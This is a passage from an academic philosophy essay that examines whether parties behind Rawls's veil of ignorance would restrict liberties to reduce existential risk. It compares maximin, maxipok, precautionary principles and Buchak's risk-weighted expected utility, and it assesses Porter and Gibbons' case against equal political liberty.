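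A party in Case One is in a similar position. Rawls asks the parties to assume that every generation complies with the principles of justice, so choosing to save is evidence that earlier generations saved too. The parties can therefore no longer infer that they are the first generation. If they choose the principle that leaves no descendants, they learn that they belong to the only generation there will ever be, and that it is poor. If they choose to save, they learn that they may belong to a much richer later generation. They would rather learn this, provided the gain is large enough, so they choose a principle under which humanity continues.

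This solution is ingenious, but it makes justice between generations depend on a disputed theory of rational choice. Parties who followed causal decision theory would have no preference, because they would think their choice had no effects. The parties' reason for continuing humanity is also entirely self-interested, since they hope to be among the well-off people who come later. If later people were going to be worse off, the same reasoning would favour having none.

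### The chance of existing

It is harder to say what the parties should choose when later people might not exist. In Case Two, the first generation gets 5 if it does not save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will exist and get 13. All generations are the same size. Gustafsson and Mogensen describe three ways to calculate the value of saving.

| What the parties treat as equally likely | Calculation | Value of saving |
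|---|---|---|
| Belonging to either generation, judging each by how well it does if it exists | ((1 + 1)/2 + 13)/2 | 7 |
| Each of the three possible positions: the first generation with a successor, the first generation without one, and the second generation | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 | 5 |
| Either result of the chance event, and then each generation that exists given that result | ((1 + 13)/2 + 1)/2 | 4 |

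The result of saving can therefore be better than, equal to or worse than the 5 from not saving. Maximin would reject saving, because the worst position is 1 with saving and 5 without it.

The method that gives 7 ignores how likely later people are to exist, so the second generation would count just as much if its chance of existing were one in a million. Under this method, a measure that made human survival far more likely would have no value if survival was already possible, which is a strange result for anyone worried about extinction.

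Counting positions, which gives 5, takes account of probabilities but has an odd effect on what the parties believe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be one generation or a thousand. Parties who treat all 1,001 positions as equally likely will be 99.9% confident that humanity has a long history, because a long history contains more positions. Gustafsson (2019), in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, calls the importance of this kind of reasoning for contract theory a surprising discovery.

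Gustafsson and Mogensen reject both methods mainly because they can make people worse off over a series of choices. In Case Three, an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the first generation has two options. One gives it 2 if the event happens and 10 if not, with no descendants either way. The other gives it 11 if the event does not happen. If the event does happen, the generation then chooses between 3 with no descendants and 7 with descendants who get only 1.

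A party using the method that gave 7 would have descendants at that point, since the average of 7 and 1 is 4, more than 3. Looking ahead, they score the option that leads there at ((7 + 11)/2 + 1)/2 = 5. The other option scores (2 + 10)/2 = 6, so they take it and end up with 2 or 10. If they had taken the option they scored at 5 and then declined to have children, they would have ended up with 3 or 11, also without descendants, so the method leaves them one point worse off whatever happens. Counting positions leads to a similar loss in another example.

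The remaining method avoids this problem. The parties find the average well-being in each possible outcome, then weight each average by the outcome's probability. In Case Three, the option with the further choice scores (4 + 11)/2 = 7.5 and the other scores 6. Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties would choose this principle, which extends Harsanyi's average utility to cases where the number of people can vary.

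It has a serious problem, which Gustafsson himself helped to find. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, imagine two people and two equally likely states of the world. Ann exists only in the first state and gets 1 there whatever anyone chooses.

| Option | Bob in the first state, with Ann | Bob in the second state, alone | Average in each state | Expected average |
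|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 1 and 7 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 and 1 | 3 |

Under both options Bob has an even chance of getting 1, but otherwise he gets 9 under B and 7 under A. B is better for him and makes no difference to Ann, yet the principle prefers A. This does little to help maximin, because Gustafsson and Spears note that the same objection applies to a rule that takes the worst-off person's outcome in each state and weights it by probability. That rule would also choose A, by 4 to 1.

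### What the parties would lose

The end of humanity lowers the average value of a life only under certain conditions. Suppose people alive today have lives worth 60 if they live them out normally, 40 if a catastrophe kills them, and 55 if they grow old as the last generation. Suppose also that if humanity continues, there will be nine more generations of the same size. The averages leave out everyone who has already died.

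| Value of each later life | Average if humanity continues | Average if a catastrophe kills everyone | Average if people stop having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 78 | 40 | 55 |
| 50 | 51 | 40 | 55 |
| 30 | 33 | 40 | 55 |

When later lives are worth 80, the parties have good reason to prevent both kinds of extinction. When later lives are worth 50, the parties would still want to avoid a catastrophe but would rather have no descendants. At 30, even being killed scores better than carrying on, which is hard to believe and counts against the principle. The length of the future makes little difference. With ninety-nine later generations at 80 instead of nine, the average rises only from 78 to 79.8, although total well-being is about ten times as great. The parties' reasoning therefore doesn't support the view that extinction is terrible because it would prevent trillions of lives.

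Rawls's single generation and English's rule also include nobody who would lose by never existing. The size of the future matters in itself only to an assembly of possible people, and under maximin that assembly may prefer an empty world. In the other set-ups, the parties' reasons to avoid a catastrophe have to come from what it might do to people who exist, such as killing them or leaving them under a tyranny.

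If a party expects to have lived half of a good life when the catastrophe comes, extinction is worth perhaps 50 to them instead of 0. The safety-first charter then scores 72.4, and the liberty-first charter is better unless *p* is above about 55%, up from 28.6%. A party following maximin would reject the figure of 50, because they might be a small child when the catastrophe happens. Extinction is worth very little to that child, so maximin still produces a tie.

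The case for safety is weakest when nobody would die early. If extinction would come only through childlessness, and the last generation's lives would be worth 90, the liberty-first charter scores at least 90 however high *p* is, while the safety-first charter scores 73.2. The parties could have good reason to let a government search houses for a deadly virus, but little reason to let it force people to have children.

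## 2002 to 2024: maximin and other cautious rules applied to catastrophes

Parties who might die in a catastrophe have good reason to want precautions. Bostrom argued in 2002 that maximin, though it seems a natural rule for people so afraid of the worst, gives them no reason to make extinction less likely. If humanity could die out whatever people do, extinction is the worst outcome of every option, and maximin ignores how likely that outcome is. Philosophers looking for a cautious rule have since either limited maximin to certain kinds of choice or replaced it with rules that take some account of probability.

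### When every option can end in extinction

Bostrom objected to maximin in *Existential Risks* (2002) and repeated the objection a decade later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His example of a danger nobody can remove is a change in the vacuum of space that might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. Someone who follows maximin must plan for that outcome and choose whatever brings the greatest benefit before the end. Bostrom concludes that, under maximin, everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He notes that this need not affect the difference principle.

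The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a smaller example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and people can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die either way. The death of the lake is valued at −12, and the harm the iron does to animals that drink the water at −5. The worst result of adding iron is therefore −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. But by the same reasoning, nobody should ever spend anything on a precaution against extinction, because the precaution might fail and the spending would be wasted.

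Maximin produces a tie between the two charters because precautions can fail, but a slightly more detailed scale would break the tie in favour of liberty. Suppose that people who die in the catastrophe have had a few good years first, worth 3 if they were free and 1 if they were not. Maximin then favours the liberty-first charter, even if extinction is 99% likely under that charter and 2% likely under the safety-first one.

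Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. The second-worst outcome is 100 under the liberty-first charter, which has only two possible outcomes, and 10 under the safety-first charter. So leximin also favours the liberty-first charter, however large *p* is. That charter wins because it has fewer kinds of bad outcome, even though one of them may be almost certain.

This result depends on how the parties list the possibilities. Rawls's own example of maximin listed circumstances, with a result for each decision in each circumstance. The parties could do the same:

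| Circumstance | Liberty-first charter | Safety-first charter |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, and officials respect the limits on their powers | 100 | 80 |
| No threat, but officials make their powers permanent | 100 | 10 |
| A threat that precautions would stop | 0 | 80 |
| A threat that nothing would stop | 0 | 0 |

The results for the liberty-first charter are now 0, 0, 100 and 100, from worst to best, and those for the safety-first charter are 0, 10, 80 and 80. Leximin now favours the safety-first charter, because its second-worst result is 10 and the liberty-first charter's is 0. The dangers have not changed, and a sensible rule should not reverse its ranking because someone has drawn up the table differently.

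The minimax regret rule deals better with threats that nothing can stop. For each circumstance, the parties work out how far each charter falls short of the better one, and they choose the charter whose largest shortfall is smaller. Both charters score 0 in the last row, so that row doesn't affect the choice. The largest shortfall is 80 for the liberty-first charter, in the third row, and 90 for the safety-first charter, in the second, so the parties would narrowly choose liberty. If restricted survival were worth 95 instead of 80, the largest shortfalls would be 95 and 90, and the parties would choose safety. The same rule favours adding the iron in Hansson's example. But it ignores probability, so it gives the same answer whether a stoppable threat is nearly certain or very unlikely.

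### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom himself suggests maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", by which he means any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He calls this rule maxipok. Permanent tyranny counts as an existential disaster, so maxipok favours the liberty-first charter if *p* is below 12%, the same result as when the parties drew a line above both catastrophes.

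Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims besides preventing disaster. Many of the precautions he recommends, such as tracking asteroids, stockpiling antidotes and rehearsing emergency quarantines, would restrict freedom very little. He also favours developing surveillance technology, though he admits that dictators could use it. He hopes that citizens will also be able to watch the authorities.

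Maxipok gives strange results if people treat it as a complete rule. Suppose two charters each have a 12% chance of catastrophe. The first gives an 80% chance of surviving in freedom and an 8% chance of surviving with restrictions, and the second reverses these figures. Maxipok ranks the charters equally, though almost anyone would prefer the first.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends work by the philosopher Martin Peterson to prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a principle always rejects the option more likely to lead to catastrophe, and accepts both options if catastrophe is equally likely. This principle contradicts the plausible requirement that, other things equal, an option improves when a good outcome swaps probabilities with a better but less likely one. Some defenders of precaution had hoped to avoid Peterson's results by saying the principle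 is meant for cases in which people cannot compare all the probabilities or values. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains even in those cases.

Stewart concedes that a defender of precaution might use other considerations to choose between options equally likely to end in catastrophe. The parties could then choose the freer of the two charters with a 12% risk. But they would still have to prefer a heavily restrictive charter with a 12% risk to a free one with a 12.1% risk, and that seems like a great deal of freedom to give up to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

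Maxipok works best if all acceptable futures are about equally good. The research organisation Forethought, in *Against Maxipok*, calls this kind of assumption "Dichotomy", meaning that possible futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one very bad. The two acceptable outcomes in the charter example are worth 80 and 100, so treating them as equal does little harm, but it would do a great deal if restricted survival were worth only 30. With *p* at 15%, the liberty-first charter would then have an expected utility of 85 and the safety-first charter 27.4, yet maxipok would still favour safety. One reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that people should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. That is fair, but maxipok could easily give a bad answer in the charter case, because choosing safety means aiming for the worse of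 two acceptable outcomes.

### Gardiner's precautionary principle

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, defended maximin in 2006 by limiting it to choices that meet Rawls's conditions. He wanted to save the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before scientists are certain it will happen. Critics had objected that the principle was so vague that anyone could use it to stop any activity by imagining a disaster the activity might cause.

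In Gardiner's example, option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Maximin favours B, which seems right, because another $50 is not worth the danger of being shot.

In other cases maximin looks much too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Rawls's conditions explain the difference. In the shooting example, the chooser cares little about the extra money and could hardly accept the worst outcome, but neither condition has to hold in the numerical example.

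Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. He compares his principle to buying insurance. He thinks it fits climate change well because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of cutting emissions is large but manageable for the world economy.

The choice between the charters fits his conditions less well. Under the safety-first charter people give up liberties for protection, and someone who puts liberty before wealth cannot say that people care little about losing it. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes this condition to mean instead that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On his interpretation, the parties could value liberty highly and still refuse to risk extinction for it. But permanent tyranny may be just as unacceptable, and none of the charters avoids both.

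Gardiner's demand for realism partly answers Bostrom. Few people would let a disturbance from a distant galaxy affect their decisions. If the parties can also ignore the 2% chance that precautions fail, maximin favours the safety-first charter, provided that tyranny is better than extinction. If they cannot ignore it, maximin again ranks the charters equally.

The answer depends on where the parties draw the line between realistic and unrealistic threats. If they draw it at 2%, improving the precautions enough to cut the risk of failure from 2.1% to 1.9% changes the answer, while cutting it from 30% to 3% does not. They also need some idea of the probabilities to draw the line, although the principle is meant for people who don't have them. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, treats this as a serious problem for defenders of precaution.

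Hopster thinks people should accept weaker evidence for worse disasters, but only if there is first enough evidence to take the threat seriously. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks will do terrible damage to human health. Hopster would not ban the networks, because the fear has no credible scientific basis, and the size of the imagined disaster cannot make up for that. He admits that the threshold for enough evidence is vague but says there are clear cases on both sides of it. This test helps with phone networks, but it does not tell the parties what to do about a 2% risk that precautions against extinction will fail.

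Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, questions whether Gardiner's principle is needed, arguing that people could reach the same conclusions by treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility. In the shooting example, they would assign option A a 50% chance of getting them shot and would certainly choose B. This is a good objection in such simple cases, but for the charters the answer would again depend on how the parties listed the outcomes.

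### Dangerous precautions

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, which would ban any activity that might lead to a catastrophe, however weak the evidence. He argued that the principle defeats itself, because a ban might also lead to a catastrophe. The principle would forbid both charters, since one may end in extinction and the other in extinction or permanent tyranny.

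*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a related criticism of writers who apply Rawls's reasoning to real policies. Its main example is the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that rapid cuts in emissions might disrupt people's lives for a time but slower cuts risk the end of civilisation, so the present generation must make the rapid cuts.

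According to Steigleder and colleagues, this resembles Rawls's argument less than it seems. Rawls could specify who was choosing, what the options were and what the choosers did not know. Climate policy has no single chooser. A government that cuts emissions quickly may lose the next election to one that does nothing, or its factories may move abroad. People also don't know in enough detail what a worldwide energy system without emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. So it is misleading to describe the choice as one between a dangerous option and a safe, fairly cheap one, because the supposedly safe option may carry catastrophic risks of its own.

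The parties are still inside Rawls's thought experiment, so they do not have to worry about losing an election. But the safety-first charter has a 10% chance of ending in tyranny, so calling it simply "safe" would be the mistake that Steigleder and colleagues criticise.

### Sunstein on unknown probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had long criticised the precautionary principle. In 2024 he gave a qualified defence of maximin for choices under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921.

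Sunstein, who uses AI as one of his examples, asks whether the chance that it will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a good basis for an answer. Having a number does not always help. *Existential Risks* mentions a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union between one in three and one in two. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought such a war was certain and would kill everyone.

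Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin in these cases. The weakest is that maximin is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe and don't need a special rule to see that. Sunstein agrees that real precautions rarely require so small a sacrifice. Removing every danger from AI would mean giving up enormous benefits to health, safety and wealth, and removing every danger from pandemics might mean staying at home indefinitely. He concludes that the important question is whether people should follow maximin when it requires a large sacrifice.

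Economists also object, as Arrow did, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken because it assumes that the chooser knows the odds. Someone who gives up a wonderful life to avoid a one-in-a-million risk is being absurdly cautious, but may not be if they have no idea whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. He admits that the objection still has some force if people know that the risk lies within a narrow range of very small probabilities.

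Other economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought that people could be treated as if they gave every event a probability, and Harsanyi had argued similarly from people's choices between bets. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but it does not follow that the dogs know how dangerous the cars are. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone already has the probabilities they need, but it doesn't show that the parties should use maximin when they lack those probabilities.

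The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that complete uncertainty is rare. People can often place a risk within a range, such as 2% to 30%, and he recommends checking whether the same option is best throughout that range. Without extra weight on bad outcomes, the charters in the example are equally good when *p* is 28.6%. If the parties know only that *p* is between 5% and 25%, they should choose the liberty-first charter, and if it is between 35% and 60%, they should choose the safety-first charter. If the range is 10% to 50%, this method does not settle the choice.

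In such cases Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first option. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. People can make this rough comparison without probabilities.

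Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that will almost certainly arrive. He therefore concludes that maximin is most suitable when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and people would lose little by rejecting that option. He still thinks it reasonable to take strong measures against a real catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting for more information would be unwise.

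The charters do not meet Sunstein's test as they stand, because their worst outcomes are the same. If precautions never failed, choosing safety would raise the worst outcome from 0 to 10 and lower the best from 100 to 80, which is a poor case for maximin. If extinction were also worth −1,000 rather than 0, choosing safety would raise the worst outcome by 1,010 and still lower the best by only 20, which is a very strong case. To apply the test, the parties have to say how much worse extinction is than tyranny, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about probabilities.

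### Buchak's extra weight on bad outcomes

Lara Buchak thinks people can be cautious without ignoring probabilities. Her theory allows them to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, but good outcomes still count. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) illustrates this with a choice between two careers. Someone values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure at 0. They have a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has an expected utility of 1 and law 0.99, so maximising expected utility means choosing music. Buchak thinks choosing law is just as reasonable, since people have only one life and may not want to spend it as a failed musician.

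Her method starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. If *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst and so on, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is:

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *P*₂ is the probability of getting *u*₂ or better, and *P*₃ is the probability of getting *u*₃ or better. The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the person is cautious. Music then scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and law scores 0.9801.

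With the same function, the parties can score the safety-first charter. They have a 98% chance of at least tyranny, worth 10 more than extinction, and an 88% chance of restricted survival, worth another 70:

0 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.88² × 70 = 63.8

The liberty-first charter scores 100 × (1 − *p*)². The two scores are equal when *p* is about 20.1%, down from 28.6% without the extra weight. So caution makes the parties more willing to restrict liberty, but they would still keep every liberty at a 15% risk of extinction. The table shows what happens as they become more cautious.

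| Weighting function | Score of the safety-first charter | *p* at which the charters are equal |
|---|---|---|
| *r*(*x*) = *x* | 71.4 | 28.6% |
| *r*(*x*) = *x*² | 63.8 | 20.1% |
| *r*(*x*) = *x*^2.5 | 60.4 | 18.3% |
| *r*(*x*) = *x*^10 | 27.7 | 12.1% |
| *r*(*x*) = *x*^50 | 3.8 | 6.4% |

As the exponent grows, the threshold falls towards 2%, which is the risk of extinction under the safety-first charter. Extremely cautious parties would therefore choose that charter whenever it made extinction even slightly less likely. Bostrom's objection is a problem for parties who look only at the worst outcome, but not for extremely cautious parties who also consider how likely it is.

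Buchak thinks there is a limit to how cautious people may be. She tentatively suggests that it is just about reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. This is slightly more cautious than using *x*^2.5, and it would put the threshold for the charters at about 18% if *r* is a power of *x*. She considers maximin unreasonable because it leaves no room for taking a chance on something good.

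### Caution on behalf of other people

Buchak thinks that when people decide for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She had defended this principle in 2017. Her example is a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution.

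Buchak applies the principle to climate policy with an example. If the present generation does not limit emissions, future people face a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise get 500. If it does limit them, the chance of disaster falls to 1%, but future people otherwise get 0. Their expected utility is −25 without limits and −100 with them, so maximizing expected utility favors not limiting emissions. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², the scores are about −524 without limits and −199 with them, so limiting emissions is better. Since nobody knows how future people feel about risk, she thinks the present generation should limit emissions.

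Rawls's parties are in a similar position if they act as trustees for citizens whose attitudes to risk they do not know. Buchak's principle would therefore give them a reason to be cautious, though not as cautious as Rawls wanted, even if they knew all the probabilities. Rawls never managed to provide such a reason with maximin.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates this kind of caution from pessimism about unknown probabilities. A pessimist who knows only that a risk lies within some range acts as if the worst figure were correct. Buchak argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes is a better basis for both Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle. One difficulty with pessimism is that the choice between the charters can depend on which of the two dangers people know less about. If *p* lies between 5% and 40%, pessimistic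 parties use 40%, so the liberty-first charter scores 60 and loses to the safety-first charter, which scores 71.4. But if they also know only that the chance of tyranny lies between 5% and 50%, they must use 50% for that. With the chance of extinction still at 2%, the safety-first charter then scores 43.4 and loses.

### Objections from Gustafsson and Nebel

In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Gustafsson argued that the parties would sometimes reject Rawls's principle even if they had no idea how likely they were to be any particular person. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Bob 4 each, while another tosses a coin and gives one of them 3 and the other 100. Ann and Bob would both want the coin toss, so a party would want it too, even without knowing the chance of being Ann. The difference principle seems to forbid it, because the worse-off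 person would end up with 3 instead of 4. Rawls could reply that his principle compares people's prospects over a whole life, so those prospects should be compared before the coin lands.

Buchak's theory handles this case well. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², the coin toss is worth 3 + 0.25 × 97 = 27.25 to each of them. But in 2020 Jacob Nebel found a related problem for her theory. He argued that cautious parties behind the veil can choose something that everyone in their society would reject. Mogensen's *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) gives a version with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and a lottery with 100 tickets. The table replaces the money in his example with illustrative levels of welfare.

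| Tickets | Option E: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option F: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90 to 99 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both use *r*(*x*) = *x*², Afryea values E at 0.990 and F at 1, and Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.020, so both prefer F. But a party who has an equal chance of being either of them faces a 45% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 5% chance of 2 under both options, and is therefore indifferent. If F also left each person 0.001 worse off, the party would choose E, although Afryea and Beom-seok would still prefer F.

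This is a serious objection to using caution behind the veil to derive principles of distribution, because the veil is supposed to help people choose in everyone's interests. The objection matters less for extinction. It arises because Afryea and Beom-seok get different results from the same ticket. When a catastrophe kills everyone, they all get the same result, and what is best for each person is also best for a party who might be any of them. Tyranny is different, since the people who run it may do very well.

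### When survival might turn out badly

Caution can also count against keeping humanity going. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, enough aversion to risk could make it better to bring about voluntary extinction than to prevent extinction, because the future may contain a great deal of suffering if humanity survives.

Suppose humanity's future has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 30% chance of being terrible, with a value of −100. Extinction has a value of 0. The expected utility of survival is 40, so someone who maximises expected utility would prefer survival. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², survival scores −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is slightly better. Someone this cautious would prefer survival only if the chance of a good future were above about 71%. Someone who followed maximin would prefer extinction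 if there were any chance of a terrible future.

Pettigrew thinks this shows how unreliable it is to set priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever follows. He does not treat it as a reason to end humanity. But anyone who uses caution to argue against extinction has to explain why it doesn't support ending humanity instead.

Mogensen's explanation starts from Buchak's reason for caution, which is respect for those who will bear the risk. Mogensen thinks this respect means considering how good each person's own prospects are. This is possible when the same people exist whatever happens. But someone who exists only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so there is no sensible way to say how good their prospects are overall. Respect for people's attitudes to risk therefore cannot show that it would be better for future generations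 not to exist.

Mogensen's objection also weakens Buchak's case for precaution, since most choices that affect the distant future also affect who will live in it. Buchak could not argue that humanity should survive for future people's sake by appealing to respect for their attitudes to risk. Her argument could still apply to the people a catastrophe would kill, because they already exist and have prospects that a charter can improve or worsen.

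## 2024: the argument that extinction risk counts against equal political liberty

The safety-first charter would let a government restrict any basic liberty to prevent extinction. Porter and Gibbons object to only one of Rawls's liberties, the equal right to vote and hold office, because they doubt that democracies are always the best at preventing extinction. Their argument doesn't use maximin.

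### The four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The parties know the general facts about existential risk and about how voters and politicians behave.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy people's lives or their moral powers in whichever generation it happened, so the parties care a great deal about preventing one.
3. Voters are often ignorant and irrational, and elected governments neglect the long term, so it is doubtful whether democracy always keeps the risk as low as possible.
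4. The parties therefore have a reason to permit some liberal systems that are not democratic.

Rawls lets the parties know general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons think these include the dangers of asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as well as the ordinary failings of voters. The parties don't need to know how likely any of these catastrophes is.

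The second step relies partly on English's rule, since nobody would want earlier generations to have left them facing a high risk of extinction. Porter and Gibbons also give an argument that applies to a single generation. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. Even if the true figure is ten times lower, or about 1.7%, they think no generation would want principles that made the danger harder to reduce. That seems right, since the people in danger include everyone alive.

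The third step needs the most evidence, but nobody can get it directly by waiting to see which countries prevent extinction. Porter and Gibbons instead look at how well democracies make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Most existential risks are remote, individually unlikely and hard to understand, so a system that makes such decisions badly will probably handle these risks badly too.

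A single vote almost never decides an election, so people gain very little from studying policy before they vote. Decades of research have found that typical voters don't know basic facts about their political institutions or the candidates, and politicians have every reason to offer these voters what they want. Voters also have little reason to think carefully. Someone with a foolish belief about the economy loses almost nothing by voting on it, but may lose friends by giving it up. Elected politicians prefer policies with benefits that voters will notice soon, and they can leave the burdens to people who cannot vote yet. For example, a stockpile of protective equipment for a pandemic thirty years away will win very few votes. Porter and Gibbons accept that people are short-sighted under every political system, but they think elections make this worse.

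Porter and Gibbons explain the last step with a story about a man who has to bet on several horse races before he can study the horses. A colt limps past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in even worse shape, but the man has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. Porter and Gibbons think the parties should regard democracy in much the same way. They recommend political experimentalism, which permits societies to try various systems and compare the results, rather than a particular replacement. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more about politics, and lottocracy, in which randomly chosen citizens replace elected politicians.

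### How much they claim

Porter and Gibbons ask the parties to compare Rawls's two principles with a version that leaves out only the requirement of equal political liberty. This version would keep freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity, the difference principle and everything else. An ordinary dictatorship would still be unjust, and a society could remain a democracy if it wanted to.

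They also claim only that the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, and they allow that other reasons might outweigh it. They don't claim to know that democracy is worse than the alternatives at preventing extinction, or that any particular system is better. They set aside the argument from self-respect, which they call Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty. In a footnote they state, but don't defend, their belief that Rawls's other arguments for democracy fail and that existential risk would outweigh those arguments even if they succeeded.

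Their less restrained conclusion is that the parties might also have reason to reject any of Rawls's other requirements that made extinction harder to prevent. The argument is therefore not limited to political liberty. Someone who showed that free speech about virology raised the risk of a pandemic could use the same argument against freedom of speech.

### Two passages in Rawls

Porter and Gibbons support their argument with a remark in *Political Liberalism* that they say readers often overlook. Rawls accepts that another principle, which philosophers sometimes call the zeroth principle, may come before his first. It requires a society to meet its citizens' basic needs, at least to the extent necessary for them to understand and use their rights. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody's needs met, so Porter and Gibbons infer that preventing one must be among the parties'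 chief concerns.

The basic-needs principle is good evidence that Rawls did not put liberty before everything, but it supports only the second step of the argument. It would justify unequal votes if they kept people alive, and nobody knows whether they would.

Porter and Gibbons also rely on Rawls's conditions for unequal liberty. The inequality must benefit the people who have less of the liberty, and they must be able to accept it in return for better protection of their other liberties. Rawls describes political liberty as subordinate to the other freedoms, so he might allow some people to have less of it if this made everyone's other freedoms more secure. On this view, a citizen with fewer votes than their neighbour could still be better off, because both would be less likely to die in a catastrophe.

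This use of Rawls goes further than the rest of the argument supports. Rawls requires an actual benefit to the person with the lesser liberty, but Porter and Gibbons offer only a possible one. Someone with one vote would be unlikely to accept their neighbour having three if nobody knew whether this made either of them safer.

Their comparison with economics is more persuasive. Rawls thought a theory of justice could not settle in advance whether a society should have private ownership or socialism, because the answer depends on its history and circumstances. Porter and Gibbons ask why the same should not be true of political systems. They acknowledge that Rawls would have an answer, since he thought democracy was valuable in itself but never said this of either economic system.

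### Objections from within Rawls's theory

The priority of liberty applies only under favourable conditions. Porter and Gibbons argue that conditions can be favourable even while humanity could die out, because Rawls thought they were reasonably favourable in the United States at a time when everyone knew about nuclear weapons. As a reading of Rawls this is surely correct. It answers the objection that existential risk does not count against his two principles because they do not apply until that risk is gone.

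Another possible defence is that Rawls designed his principles for a "well-ordered" society, in which nearly everyone acts justly. McLaughlin thinks a similar assumption explains why theorists of climate justice say so little about extinction. They assume that people will keep warming within a just limit, so the worst cases never arise. Porter and Gibbons answer that just people can be ignorant and short-sighted, as Rawls says, and that an asteroid could hit a just society as easily as an unjust one. Their answer works less well for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which would usually involve someone acting very unjustly, although a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic in any society.

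The strains of commitment may seem to rule out unequal votes, since people with fewer votes might be unable to keep the agreement. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls worried about positions in which people could not develop their moral powers, and that their proposal is meant to protect those powers. Their reply is reasonable if people with fewer votes keep their other liberties, but they assume that people with more votes will allow this.

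Rawls also has the parties leave many decisions to later stages. After the parties choose the principles, delegates design a constitution, which may limit majorities through judicial review or supermajority rules. The delegates could presumably address extinction risk too, perhaps by setting up an independent agency to prevent pandemics. Porter and Gibbons reply that the delegates have much less freedom than the parties, and that democracies with very different constitutions have nearly all neglected existential risk.

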